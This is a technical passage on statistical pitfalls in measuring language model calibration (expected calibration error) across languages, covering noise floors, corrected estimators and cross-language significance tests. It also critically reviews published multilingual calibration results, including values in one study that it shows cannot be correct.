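A perfectly calibrated model almost never gets an ECE of zero on a real test. Suppose it gives ten answers a confidence of 0.5. Each has a 50% chance of being right, so the number of right answers varies like the number of heads in ten coin tosses. It is exactly five only about 25% of the time. On average, the accuracy in this bin is about 12 points above or below 50%.

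Chance errors in each bin's accuracy partly cancel in the confidence gap, because accuracy comes out too high in some bins and too low in others. ECE takes the absolute value of each difference before averaging, so every chance error adds to it. A measured ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the noise floor, which is the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would average through chance alone on a test of the same size.

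### Deriving the floor

Boelts, Schröder and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters*, derive a formula for the floor. They needed it to check neural networks that estimate the unknown settings of scientific simulators, but the derivation works for any model that attaches a confidence to its answers:

1. Take a bin with n_b answers and a confidence of p_b. If the model is calibrated, the number of right answers follows a binomial distribution, and the accuracy has a standard deviation of √(p_b(1 − p_b) / n_b).
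2. With enough answers in the bin, the accuracy roughly follows a normal distribution centred on p_b. The average distance of a normal variable from its centre is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation.
3. In ECE, the bin has a weight of w_b = n_b / n. Multiplying by this weight, and writing n_b as w_b × n, gives the bin's contribution: √(2/(πn)) × √(w_b p_b(1 − p_b)).

Adding up the bins gives

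floor ≈ √(2/(πn)) × Σ_b √(w_b p_b(1 − p_b)).

For the running example with 1,000 questions, the formula gives these values, all in points:

| Confidence | A: answers | A: average chance error | A: contribution | B: answers | B: average chance error | B: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 200 | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 2.4 | 0.49 | 300 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| 0.45 | 200 | 2.8 | 0.56 | 500 | 1.8 | 0.89 |
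| All | 1,000 | | 1.5 | 1,000 | | 1.7 |

The measured ECE is 4 points in both languages, well above both floors. With 100 questions and the same mix of confidences, the floors would be √10 times as high, or 4.7 points in A and 5.5 in B. An ECE of 4 points is below both, which is why it was not evidence of miscalibration on such a small test.

The normal approximation in the second step needs enough answers in each bin. Boelts and colleagues mention a common rule of thumb that each bin should have at least five expected right answers and five expected wrong ones, and they warn that the formula can underestimate the floor on very small tests. The formula often works well even when one bin doesn't meet this rule. With 100 questions, B has only 20 answers at 0.95, and a calibrated model would get one of them wrong on average. The exact binomial calculation still gives a floor of 5.45 points for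 B, compared with 5.48 from the formula.

Boelts and colleagues use the centre of each bin for p_b, but the mean confidence in the bin is a better choice for a very confident model. The centre of a bin from 0.9 to 1 is 0.95, which gives √(p(1 − p)) = 0.22. If the mean confidence in that bin is 0.99, the correct value is 0.10, so using the centre would more than double the bin's contribution.

### Sample size and number of bins

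The formula becomes simpler if every bin holds the same number of answers. With B bins, and s as the average of √(p_b(1 − p_b)) over them,

floor ≈ 0.8 × s × √(B/n).

The floor therefore halves if the number of questions quadruples, and doubles if the number of bins does. The table uses s = 0.4, the value at a confidence of 0.8. The last row uses the number of questions in the full MMLU test.

| Questions | 5 bins | 10 bins | 15 bins |
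|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 points | 10.1 points | 12.4 points |
| 400 | 3.6 points | 5.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 3.2 points | 3.9 points |
| 14,042 | 0.60 points | 0.85 points | 1.04 points |

An ECE of 5 points in ten bins would be strong evidence of miscalibration on the full MMLU, but a calibrated model would average the same ECE on 400 questions. Two studies of the same model in the same language can also report quite different ECEs just because one used more bins or fewer questions.

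Boelts and colleagues measured the ECE of one of their own models on 1,000 test cases. It rose from 2.5 points with 5 bins to 5.9 with 50, while the noise floor rose from 1.9 to 5.6. At every number of bins they tried, the ECE stayed within the range that chance could explain.

Adding questions lowers the noise floor only if the number of answers per bin also grows. A researcher might instead use narrower bins as the test grows, so that the number of answers per bin stays below some limit over part of the confidence range. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove that the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model (again with bins weighted by width) then stays above a fixed positive number, however large the test becomes.

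In their simulations, every bin held 16 answers. ECE stayed about the same at every test size and barely differed between a calibrated and a miscalibrated model. If confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average of √(p(1 − p)) is 0.39, so the formula gives a floor of about 8 points with 16 answers per bin, whether the test has 1,600 answers or 1.6 million.

### Why the weaker language often has the higher floor

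The floor also depends on the confidence values, because √(p(1 − p)) rises from 0.10 at a confidence of 0.99 to 0.22 at 0.95, 0.40 at 0.8 and a maximum of 0.50 at 0.5.

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated in both English and Swahili, with confidences close to 0.95 in English and close to 0.5 in Swahili. With 1,000 questions per language and ten equal-count bins, the floor is 1.7 points in English and 4.0 in Swahili. The model's ECE would be more than twice as high in Swahili on average, and a reader might wrongly conclude that its confidence is less trustworthy there.

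A model that knows a language less well will usually have confidences closer to 50%, if its confidence responds to its accuracy at all. This fits the earlier point from Minderer and colleagues that chance adds less to ECE when accuracy is very high. The difference between A and B is small (1.5 against 1.7 points) because both languages have answers at all three confidence levels.

When confidence falls well below 50%, however, √(p(1 − p)) decreases again, but slowly (it is still 0.46 at 0.3). The floor is also lower when the answers occupy fewer bins. In language H, where all 1,000 answers have a confidence of 0.64, the floor is only 1.2 points. It is therefore best to compute the floor separately for each language, from the confidences the model gave. Boelts and colleagues also recommend using the actual bin counts, since assuming evenly filled bins would give a higher floor.

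Minderer and colleagues measured ECE with 100 equal-count bins on 80% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, or 400 images per bin. If the average of √(p(1 − p)) was around 0.3, the noise floor was about 1.2 points. One model's ECE stayed near 1.85 points as its pretraining data grew, but that value may have been largely chance error. The stable ECE is therefore somewhat weaker evidence that the amount of data doesn't affect calibration.

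The shape of the confidence distribution also affects the measured error of miscalibrated models. Roelofs and colleagues simulated such models with known errors, using the square root of the average squared difference between confidence and accuracy instead of the average absolute difference. With 200 answers and equal-width bins, a measured error of 12 points could come from a true error of either 5 or 8 points, depending on how the confidences were distributed. Two languages with the same measured error could therefore differ by 3 points in true error.

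### Simulating the floor

A simulation gives the floor without the normal approximation. It also shows how much ECE varies around the floor, which is necessary for deciding whether a measured value is unusually high. The procedure is similar to the one for consistency bars:

1. Draw an outcome for each answer from its confidence, as before, but keep the confidence values exactly as they are instead of resampling them.
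2. Compute ECE from these outcomes, with the same bins as for the real answers.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Take the mean of the 10,000 values as the floor, and their 95th percentile as the threshold for a significant result.

A calibrated model would exceed the threshold only 5% of the time. In the running example, the floors and approximate thresholds are:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, 1,000 questions | 1.5 points | 1.7 points |
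| Threshold, 1,000 questions | 2.6 points | 3.3 points |
| Floor, 100 questions | 4.7 points | 5.5 points |
| Threshold, 100 questions | 8 points | 10 points |

With 1,000 questions, the measured ECE of 4 points exceeds the threshold in both languages, so the model is very probably miscalibrated in both. With 100 questions, even an ECE of 7 points would not be unusual for a calibrated model.

Subtracting the floor from the measured ECE usually underestimates the true error. Suppose the model is overconfident by 4 points at every level in A. On a test of 1,000 questions, its measured ECE will average about 4.2 points, so chance adds only 0.2 points, although the floor is 1.5. When the true difference between confidence and accuracy in a bin is large compared with the chance variation, measured accuracy rarely crosses the diagonal, so the chance errors in that bin mostly cancel. Roelofs and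 colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where the upward bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models and generally shrank as the true error grew.

On 100 questions, the same overconfident model would average about 6.3 points, compared with 4.7 for a calibrated one. Both averages are below the threshold of 8, so a test of this size would usually miss a true error of 4 points.

Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often tests of different sizes miss a real calibration error. They simulated models with confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1 and allowed a false alarm for 5% of calibrated models. With fewer than 500 answers, the true error had to exceed 10 points to be detected reliably. Detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 answers. These figures use the squared version of the error and evenly spread confidences, so the exact sizes will differ for a language model,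 but a calibration error of a few points in one language is hard to establish with a few hundred questions.

### Corrected estimators

Several estimators try to remove the effect of chance from the measured error itself. The simplest correction works on squared differences. In each bin, the expected squared difference between confidence and accuracy is the true squared difference plus the variance of the accuracy. The variance can be estimated from the data as acc_b(1 − acc_b) / (n_b − 1). Subtracting it gives

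debiased squared error = Σ_b w_b × [(conf_b − acc_b)² − acc_b(1 − acc_b) / (n_b − 1)].

With 1,000 questions, the squared error in both A and B is 0.0016 and the correction is 0.0005, which leaves 0.0011. The square root of that is 3.3 points, compared with 4 before the correction. With 100 questions and about the same accuracies, the correction in A would be 0.0055, which is larger than the squared error. The result would be negative, which is best read as no detectable miscalibration. Absolute differences have no equally simple correction, because the amount that chance adds to them depends on the true difference, which is unknown.

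Roelofs and colleagues propose another estimator, the monotonic sweep. It starts with two equal-count bins and adds one at a time until accuracy falls from one bin to the next. It then computes the error using the last number of bins before that drop. They reason that such a drop is probably noise, which means the bins have become too small.

They compared the estimators on simulated data that imitated ten real image classifiers. Averaged over models and test sizes, the sweep had about 30% less bias than the debiased estimator with equal-count bins, but the debiased estimator was better for perfectly calibrated models. Both beat ordinary ECE with equal-width bins. They then used the measured error to choose among three ways of recalibrating each classifier. Using the sweep, they chose the best method for seven of the ten classifiers, compared with three using ordinary ECE.

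Like isotonic regression, the sweep assumes that accuracy rises with confidence. If the relationship is reversed, as it was for Phi-4 in Indonesian, accuracy may already fall between the first two bins. The sweep would then use a single bin, and its result would equal the size of the confidence gap.

### Estimating the error on held-out answers

V-ECE, an estimator by Berta and colleagues, tests a recalibration method on held-out answers. For absolute differences, the method first uses part of the answers to learn where the model is overconfident and where it is underconfident. For each remaining answer, V-ECE takes confidence minus outcome if the method predicts overconfidence at that confidence level, and outcome minus confidence if it predicts underconfidence. The estimate is the average of these values.

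If the predicted directions are right, the average is close to the true calibration error. Wrong predictions can only lower its expected value. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the expected average is zero, because the held-out outcomes were not used to predict the directions. Ordinary ECE has a positive expected value even for a perfectly calibrated model, because the same outcomes determine both the direction and the size of each difference.

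To test this, Berta and colleagues generated artificial outcomes for 176 classifiers of tabular data (such as spreadsheet rows), so they knew each classifier's true error. The median true error was 1.2 points, and the test sets had between 915 and 10,177 cases.

| Estimator | Median ratio of estimate to true error | Share of estimates above the true error |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, 15 equal-width bins | 1.33 | 88% |
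| ECE, 15 equal-count bins | 1.21 | 75% |
| V-ECE | 0.84 | 27% |

Half of the equal-width ECEs were at least 33% too high, even on fairly large test sets. V-ECE was usually too low, but typically by less. Using both is helpful when there are a limited number of questions per language, because they tend to err in opposite directions.

V-ECE's guarantee applies to its average over many tests, so a single estimate can still be too high. In this comparison, 83 of 528 raw estimates were negative. Berta and colleagues replace negative estimates with zero, which makes each one more accurate but can push the average slightly above the true error when that error is very small. They also report a proof that no unbiased estimator of calibration error exists, even in the simplest setting. None of these tests used language models.

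### Cumulative measures

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues plot the running total of outcome minus confidence, divided by n. The line's greatest distance from zero and its range (the difference between its highest and lowest points, counting the zero at the start) both measure miscalibration without bins.

Chance moves these measures away from zero too, but the expected size is known. Let

σ = (1/n) × √(Σ p_i(1 − p_i)),

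where the sum runs over all the answers and p_i is the confidence of answer i. For a perfectly calibrated model on a large test, the greatest distance averages 1.25σ and the range averages 1.60σ. Both shrink towards zero as the number of answers grows, and no choice of bins can change them.

In language A, with 1,000 questions, σ is 1.07 points, so the greatest distance would average about 1.3 points if the model were calibrated. The measured distance is about 4 points, or 3.7σ. In language B, σ is 1.38 points and the same distance is 2.9σ. The evidence of miscalibration is therefore strong in both languages but weaker in B, where individual outcomes are harder to predict.

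The advantage over ECE is larger when confidence takes many different values. For 1,000 answers with confidences around 0.8, the greatest distance would average about 1.6 points by chance, half the noise floor of ten-bin ECE.

The drawback is that errors in opposite directions can partly cancel. In language F, the model was underconfident by 3 points at 0.45 confidence and overconfident by 5 and 20 points at the two higher levels. The running total rises to 1.5 points, returns to zero and then falls to −4. Its greatest distance from zero is therefore 4 points, as in B, although F has an ECE of 7. The range is more informative here, at 5.5 points in F and about 4 in B. A researcher who wants a single test for miscalibration could use the range, then a reliability diagram to find where the errors are.

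### Testing a difference between two languages

If a model shows significant calibration error in Swahili but not in English, its calibration doesn't necessarily differ between the two languages. The Swahili ECE might be just above its threshold and the English ECE just below, so the difference between them needs a separate test.

On a parallel test set, the two sets of answers aren't independent. A question that is hard in English is usually hard in Swahili, so the model tends to make some of its confident errors on the same questions. Resampling whole questions preserves this connection:

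1. Draw n question numbers at random, with repeats allowed.
2. Collect the confidence and outcome for each of those questions in both languages. If a question comes up twice, include it twice in both.
3. Compute the confidence gap in each language, and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat 10,000 times, and keep the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

Asking the same questions in both languages can narrow the 95% interval for the difference between their confidence gaps. In each language, the variance of confidence minus outcome is the Brier score minus the squared gap, which is 0.139 in A and 0.199 in B. If the answers were independent, as they would be with different questions for each language, the variance of the difference between the gaps would be (0.139 + 0.199) / 1,000, and the interval would be ±3.6 points. If the same questions are used and confidence minus outcome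 has a correlation of 0.5 between the two languages, the interval shrinks to ±2.6 points.

Resampling works less well for ECE. Roelofs and colleagues note that it can estimate how much a calibration measure varies, but that the size of the measure's bias, a systematic error, remains unknown. Resampling also adds to the bias of ECE, because each resample adds a round of chance error to the one already in the real test. For a perfectly calibrated model, this raises the average ECE by a factor of about √2, or 1.4.

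The biases don't cancel between languages with different floors. In the earlier example of a model calibrated in both English and Swahili, the floors were 1.7 and 4.0 points, a difference of 2.3. In resampled data, the average difference would be about 3.2 points. The interval could easily exclude zero, and a researcher would then report a calibration difference that doesn't exist.

The confidence gap has no such floor, since chance is as likely to lower it as to raise it, which makes it safer for direct comparisons. But it misses errors that cancel within a language, so simulating the ECE floor in each language is also useful. If both ECEs are below their thresholds, the difference between them is not evidence that calibration differs.

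Randomly swapping the two languages' answers to each question tests whether the model behaves identically in both languages, including in its accuracy and the spread of its confidence. When accuracy differs, that hypothesis is already false, and the test could find a significant difference in ECE for that reason alone.

### When no difference shows up

The confidence gap is +4 points in both A and B, so the estimated difference is zero. With 1,000 questions and a correlation of 0.5, the interval runs from −2.6 to +2.6 points. The data are therefore compatible with the model being up to about 2.6 points more or less overconfident in B than in A. With 100 questions, the interval would run from about −8 to +8 points. The difference is not significant at either sample size, but only the 1,000-question test comes close to showing that the two gaps are similar.

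A claim that calibration is the same in two languages should therefore come with an interval. Deciding beforehand how large a difference would matter also helps. If 5 points would matter and 2 wouldn't, the test with 1,000 questions is good enough, because its whole interval lies within 5 points of zero. The test with 100 questions is inconclusive. Narrowing the interval to 1 point either side would take about 6,600 questions, whereas MGSM has 250 and XQuAD has 1,190.

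### Many languages at once

Researchers often report the mean ECE over all the languages they tested. Averaging reduces the scatter but not the noise floor, because when the true ECE is zero, chance errors can only raise the estimates and so don't cancel out.

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated in 100 languages, and each test has 400 questions, ten equal-count bins and an s of 0.4. The floor is 5.0 points in every language, and ECE in a single language has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. If the languages were independent, the mean ECE would have a standard deviation of only 0.12 points. A researcher would then report a mean ECE of about 5.0 points with a very narrow margin of error, even though it was entirely due to chance. But the mean confidence gap would be close to zero.

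The extremes are even more misleading. Among these 100 languages, the highest ECE would typically be about 8.4 points and the lowest about 2.4, so the worst language would have more than three times the measured error of the best. Readers could easily attribute this gap to the script, the language family or the amount of training data, but a second test with new questions would produce a different ranking.

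Significance tests need an adjustment for the same reason. The threshold for a single language is about 7.1 points here, and a calibrated model has a 5% chance of exceeding it. If the model is tested in 100 independent languages, it will exceed the threshold in five of them on average, and in at least one with over 99% probability. The usual correction divides the 5% by the number of languages, which raises the threshold to about 9.6 points. This correction is still valid when the languages share their questions, though it may then be stricter than necessary.

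The simulation can also provide this threshold directly. Each round simulates outcomes for all the languages, computes ECE in each, and records only the highest value. If all 100 languages were calibrated, the highest ECE among them would exceed the 95th percentile of these maxima only 5% of the time. If the floors differ much between languages, it is better to divide each ECE by that language's floor before taking the maximum. Otherwise the languages with confidences near 50% would determine the threshold for all the others.

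## What studies have measured across languages

Most published comparisons report a higher ECE in other languages than in English. The difference ranges from zero to more than 20 points, depending on the model, the test and the source of confidence. Accuracy is usually lower in those languages too, so working out how far confidence fell with it takes some extra arithmetic.

### Models fine-tuned on English

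Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues published the earliest of these studies, *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*, in 2022. They tested mBERT and XLM-R, two multilingual models that process text but don't generate it. They trained each model on English examples of a classification task, then tested it in other languages without further training. Confidence was the probability the model gave to the label it chose. The table shows ECE in points.

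| Task | Model | English | Mean of other languages | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | XLM-R | 7.3 | 13.3 | 19.1 (Swahili) |
| | mBERT | 5.4 | 12.3 | 45.2 (Thai) |
| XCOPA (which cause or effect is more plausible?) | XLM-R | 14.5 | 20.1 | 29.3 (Swahili) |
| | mBERT | 23.4 | 23.5 | 29.0 (Swahili) |
| MARC (Amazon reviews) | XLM-R | 7.2 | 9.7 | 13.5 (Chinese) |
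| | mBERT | 9.4 | 11.1 | 17.3 (Japanese) |
| PAWS-X (do two sentences mean the same?) | XLM-R | 1.9 | 4.3 | 5.9 (Japanese) |
| | mBERT | 3.6 | 10.3 | 15.7 (Korean) |

ECE is higher outside English in all eight rows, though by only 0.1 points for mBERT on XCOPA. One language can also affect an average a lot. Without Thai, mBERT's mean on XNLI would be 9.8 points instead of 12.3.

XLM-R's ECE tended to be higher in languages with less pretraining text and in languages whose grammar is less like English. Across the four tasks, ECE's correlation with the logarithm of the amount of text ranged from −0.41 to −0.85, and its correlation with grammatical similarity ranged from −0.46 to −0.93. Some of these correlations were computed from very few languages (MARC has only six). Models also tend to be less accurate in such languages, so the correlations don't show whether calibration is worse than the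 lower accuracy alone would make it.

Yang and colleagues extended this work to question answering in 2023. They trained mBERT, XLM-R, mT5, mBART and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on English questions, then tested them in English and other languages. On XQuAD, the models' average error rate was 33% in English and 56% in the other languages. Their average ECE was 7.3 points in English and 18.0 in the other languages. With 1,190 questions per language and ten bins, the noise floor is about 3 points, so chance can't explain the difference.

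They stress that ECE rose by 145% and the error rate by only about 70%. These percentages are hard to compare because they depend on the starting values in English. In percentage points, the error rate rose by 23.4 and ECE by 10.7. If the models were overconfident at every confidence level in all the languages, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, so mean confidence fell by 12.7 points, a little over half as much as accuracy did.

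Training only on English probably accounts for some of the gap. XQuAD's questions come from the same source as the English training questions, so the English test was unusually similar to the training data. On TyDiQA, which comes from a different source, XLM-R had an ECE of 14.1 points in English and 14.8 on average over all nine languages. mT5 still had a gap, with 18.5 in English and 24.4 on average, but it disappeared after training on TyDiQA questions in all nine languages (19.2 in English and 18.0 on average). However, TyDiQA's questions differ between languages, so these comparisons are rougher than those on XQuAD.

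### Eight model families on the same exam

In a study first released in 2025 and revised in 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested newer models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, from eight families. Each model answered 1,000 MMMLU questions in each of 15 languages. Each prompt began with eight solved examples in the same language, and confidence was the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer letter. In the table, "other" is the average over the 14 languages other than English. Zhou and colleagues don't report accuracy for Qwen3 or Olmo3.

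| Model | Accuracy: English | Accuracy: other | ECE: English | ECE: other | AUROC: English | AUROC: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 61.2% | 41.2% | 4.6 | 23.1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Aya | 57.4% | 45.4% | 20.7 | 26.8 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Mistral | 54.0% | 24.3% | 23.9 | 34.2 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 | 65.6% | 45.6% | 15.8 | 21.2 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Phi | 73.1% | 43.3% | 20.5 | 27.1 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
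| DeepSeek | 47.1% | 27.6% | 9.1 | 26.2 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 | not reported | not reported | 12.1 | 13.7 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Olmo3 | not reported | not reported | 28.7 | 27.2 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

For Qwen3 and Olmo3, ECE is nearly the same in English as in other languages, and Olmo3 is badly calibrated in all of them. Qwen3's 95% interval is 8.2 to 17.1 points in English and 13.2 to 15.6 in the other languages, so the true difference could be several points in either direction. Without accuracy figures, we can't check whether the two models' accuracy falls while their calibration error stays the same. Their AUROC does fall outside English, by 8 or 9 points on a 100-point scale, which makes their confidence less useful for deciding which answers to trust.

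Zhou and colleagues suggest that training on more languages narrows the calibration gap between English and other languages. Qwen2.5, trained on 29 languages, had an ECE 5.5 points higher outside English, while the difference for Qwen3, trained on 119, was 1.6 points. This compares only two models, and they also differ in other ways, including the total amount of training data.

### Impossible ECE values

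Some of these ECE values can't be right. Mistral's ECE in Arabic is 41.18 points and its Brier score is 0.1187. ECE can't exceed the square root of the Brier score computed on the same answers, which is 34.5 points here. Ten of the 90 rows in the per-language MMMLU tables exceed this limit: five for Mistral, four for DeepSeek and one for Phi. Accuracy is below 14% in all ten.

The paper cites standard definitions of ECE and the Brier score and specifies ten equal-width bins, but gives no formula for either. LLaMA3's impossible ECE in Chinese suggested that the program averaged the bins without weighting them by size, and the ten rows fit that explanation well. When a model gets almost nothing right, the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin is roughly the bin's confidence. An unweighted average over ten occupied bins is therefore close to 50 points, even if nearly all the answers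 had low confidence. Mistral's ECE is 49.7 points in Bengali, where its accuracy is 0.1%, and DeepSeek's is 49.1 points in Korean, where its accuracy is 1.1%.

The published intervals also suggest that nearly empty bins counted as much as full ones. With 1,000 answers and Phi's English Brier score of 0.179, a 95% interval for ordinary ECE should be about 5 points wide. The published one runs from 16.3 to 28.7 points, more than twice as wide. Equal weighting of bins would produce such wide intervals, although resampling a smaller set of questions could too.

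Other values are possible but implausible. LLaMA3's ECE in Swahili is 23.8 points, so its reliability term would have to be at least 0.057. With a Brier score of 0.215 and an uncertainty term of 0.218, its resolution would have to be at least 0.061. The same calculation for English gives at least 0.063. LLaMA3's confidence would have to vary with its accuracy almost as much in Swahili as in English, yet its AUROC is 0.61 in Swahili and 0.80 in English.

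Unweighted bins would exaggerate LLaMA3's language gap in particular. Its mean confidence is below 50% in every language except English, so its upper bins probably hold few answers in the other languages, and chance could easily move those bins' accuracy far from their confidence. The confidence gap, which doesn't use bins, averages −6.7 points outside English and is −2.5 points in English. That difference is much smaller than the one between the ECEs of 23.1 and 4.6. But errors in opposite directions cancel in the confidence gap, so the true ECE outside English could still be well above 7 points.

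The ECE results therefore don't reliably show that LLaMA3 is five times worse calibrated outside English, or that Qwen3 and Olmo3 are about equally well calibrated in English and other languages. The finding that AUROC is lower outside English is much better supported, because it appears in all eight models and AUROC doesn't depend on how confidence scores are binned.

### Reading comprehension in 122 language variants

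Zhou and colleagues also tested LLaMA3 on Belebele, with 400 questions in each language variant. Its ECE was 4.0 points in English and 10.9 on average. Every ECE in the table of these results is below the limit set by the Brier score, which makes the values more believable but doesn't prove them correct.

LLaMA3's accuracy was 0.2% in Armenian, 0.8% in Burmese, 1.5% in Georgian and 4.0% in Khmer, on a test where guessing gets 25%, and its ECE in these languages was between 64 and 73 points. The likely cause is answers in the wrong format or some other scoring fault, so these four languages should be left out. Without them, the average ECE is about 9 points.

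The remaining rows show that ECE and accuracy don't always move together:

| Language | Accuracy | ECE (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.8% | 4.0 | 0.88 |
| German | 86.8% | 13.4 | 0.72 |
| Portuguese | 86.2% | 5.6 | 0.80 |
| Arabic, in Arabic script | 79.5% | 11.8 | 0.74 |
| Japanese | 66.5% | 29.9 | 0.73 |
| Lao | 32.5% | 2.1 | 0.60 |
| Arabic, in Latin letters | 29.8% | 3.6 | 0.56 |

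LLaMA3 got only four fewer questions right in German than in English, but its ECE was more than three times as high. A calibrated model tested on 400 questions would rarely have an ECE above about 7 points, so the higher ECE in German is unlikely to be due to chance.

The two versions of Arabic show the reverse. (The table doesn't say which one is in Latin letters, but the order and the scores make it fairly clear.) Writing the questions in Latin letters lowered accuracy by about 50 points, and ECE fell from 11.8 to 3.6. Mean confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than ECE, so it must have been between 26% and 34% in Latin letters. The model's confidence had appropriately dropped to about the level of guessing, but it barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.56. Lao is similar. An ECE of 2 to 4 points is no more than chance would produce on 400 questions.

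Zhou and colleagues conclude that calibration is better in languages with more text on the web. They base this on rank correlations between the amount of text and two metrics, the Brier score (−0.59) and AUROC (0.66). Neither metric measures calibration alone. The Brier score is 0.081 in English and 0.215 in Lao, but the uncertainty term accounts for 0.112 of the 0.134 difference. ECE is lower in Lao than in English.

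### Written answers

LLaMA3's language gap looks different when the model writes its answers. On 250 MGSM maths problems per language, with the geometric mean of the token probabilities as confidence, its ECE was 18.9 points in English and averaged 42.9 in seven other languages. (Zhou and colleagues call this source of confidence "perplexity".)

If a model is overconfident in every bin, its accuracy plus its ECE equals its mean confidence. The last column adds them up:

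| Language | Accuracy | ECE (points) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 65.6% | 18.9 | 84.5% |
| Spanish | 56.4% | 27.8 | 84.2% |
| German | 51.6% | 32.5 | 84.1% |
| Russian | 47.2% | 37.9 | 85.1% |
| French | 44.8% | 40.1 | 84.9% |
| Japanese | 44.0% | 40.0 | 84.0% |
| Thai | 36.4% | 48.4 | 84.8% |
| Bengali | 14.0% | 73.3 | 87.3% |

The sum of accuracy and ECE barely changes, although accuracy falls by more than 50 points. The sum is only an upper limit on mean confidence, but it would be unlikely to stay this constant unless mean confidence did too. LLaMA3's confidence apparently averaged about 85% in every language, so the rise in ECE comes from the loss of accuracy. The same thing happens on MKQA's open questions (500 per language), where accuracy ranges from 52.0% in English to 18.4% in Japanese and the sum stays between 64% and 69%.

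A likely reason is that most tokens in a worked solution are easy to predict from the ones before, whether or not the solution is right. Their high probabilities dominate the average.

LLaMA3 was underconfident in German by about 11 points on MMMLU, but it appears to be overconfident by about 32 points on MGSM. Calling the model overconfident or underconfident in German without naming the test and the source of confidence would therefore be misleading.

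LLaMA3's stated confidence changed with the language. When it rated its confidence from 1 to 9, its ECE was 12.8 points in English and averaged 23.8 points in the other languages. Accuracy plus ECE, which approximates average confidence when a model is overconfident, fell from 78.4% in English to 44.4% in Bengali. Its ratings were therefore probably much lower in Bengali, though still too high.

With P(True), where the model judges its own answer, ECE was 11.0 points in English and 12.6 elsewhere. (The paper lists the difference between these values with the wrong sign.) The noise floor for 250 questions and ten bins is about 6 points, and a calibrated model would exceed about 9 points only 5% of the time, so both values probably reflect some real miscalibration. But the 1.6-point difference is smaller than the margin of error for the English value alone, which is 5 or 6 points. This test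 therefore can't show whether calibration by P(True) is slightly worse, slightly better or the same outside English.

P(True) still behaved differently from mean token probability, which hardly moved between English and Bengali, while P(True) fell by at least 28 points.

On multiple-choice questions, the calibration gap between English and other languages also depends on the source of confidence. Zhou and colleagues compared three ways of scoring LLaMA3 on MMMLU, two of them on only 200 questions per language. ECE was higher outside English by 18.5 points when they used the probability of the answer letter, 6.9 points when they compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, and 5.5 points when the model wrote its answer.

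### Base models and instruction tuning

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest published example of accuracy falling with little change in ECE, in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*. They tested the base versions of Gemma2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B before and after training them to follow instructions. Their main test, GlobalMMLU, has the same set of about 14,000 questions in 42 languages. To measure confidence, they scored each answer option by its perplexity and normalised the scores to add up to 1.

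These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B in five languages, before and after training on two of the instruction datasets:

| Language | Base: accuracy | Base: ECE | Tulu3: accuracy | Tulu3: ECE | Alpaca: accuracy | Alpaca: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60.3% | 2.0 | 60.9% | 9.2 | 61.1% | 13.5 |
| French | 52.5% | 2.2 | 54.1% | 7.9 | 53.8% | 15.4 |
| Arabic | 45.3% | 2.5 | 45.7% | 6.6 | 44.7% | 19.4 |
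| Bengali | 37.5% | 2.7 | 38.3% | 6.1 | 38.4% | 19.9 |
| Amharic | 29.2% | 5.5 | 30.5% | 4.7 | 30.5% | 12.4 |

The base model's accuracy is 22.8 points lower in Bengali than in English, but its expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.7 points higher. The noise floor on a test this large is about 1 point, so a small sample can't explain the result.

These ECE values imply that mean confidence was between 58.3% and 62.3% in English and between 34.8% and 40.2% in Bengali, a drop of at least 18 points. This agrees with the theory that pretraining with cross-entropy calibrates short answers, and extends the evidence beyond English. However, ECE doesn't measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and calibration was somewhat worse in Amharic, where accuracy was close to chance.

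Instruction tuning changed accuracy by less than 2 points in these five languages but usually raised ECE by much more. Whether English or Bengali looked better calibrated depended on the tuning dataset, not just on the language or the base model. ECE was higher in English after training on Tulu3, but 6.4 points higher in Bengali after training on Alpaca.

The effect was largest in Gemma2-2B. Across all 42 languages, training on a third dataset, OpenHermes, raised its accuracy from 32.6% to 37.2% and its ECE from 5.1 to 31.7 points. Huang and colleagues found overconfidence even in languages that were unlikely to be in the instruction data. In Yoruba, for example, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same.

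The base models weren't always well calibrated. Llama-3.1-8B had 19.2% accuracy and an ECE of 14.3 points on MMLU-ProX, which has up to ten options per question, before any instruction tuning.

### Label smoothing and temperature scaling

Label smoothing discourages extreme confidence by changing the target during training. Normally the model learns to give the correct token a probability of 1. With a smoothing rate β and K possible tokens, the target becomes 1 − β + β/K for the correct token and β/K for each of the others. With four tokens and a β of 0.1, the targets are 0.925 and 0.025.

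Huang and colleagues applied it only to the instruction data. After training on OpenHermes with a rate of 0.1, Gemma2-2B had an ECE of 4.4 points instead of 31.7 and an accuracy of 37.0% instead of 37.2%. Llama-3.1-8B trained on Tulu3 had an ECE of 3.8 points instead of 7.3, again with almost the same accuracy. Calibration therefore improved across 42 languages, with no new data in most of them.

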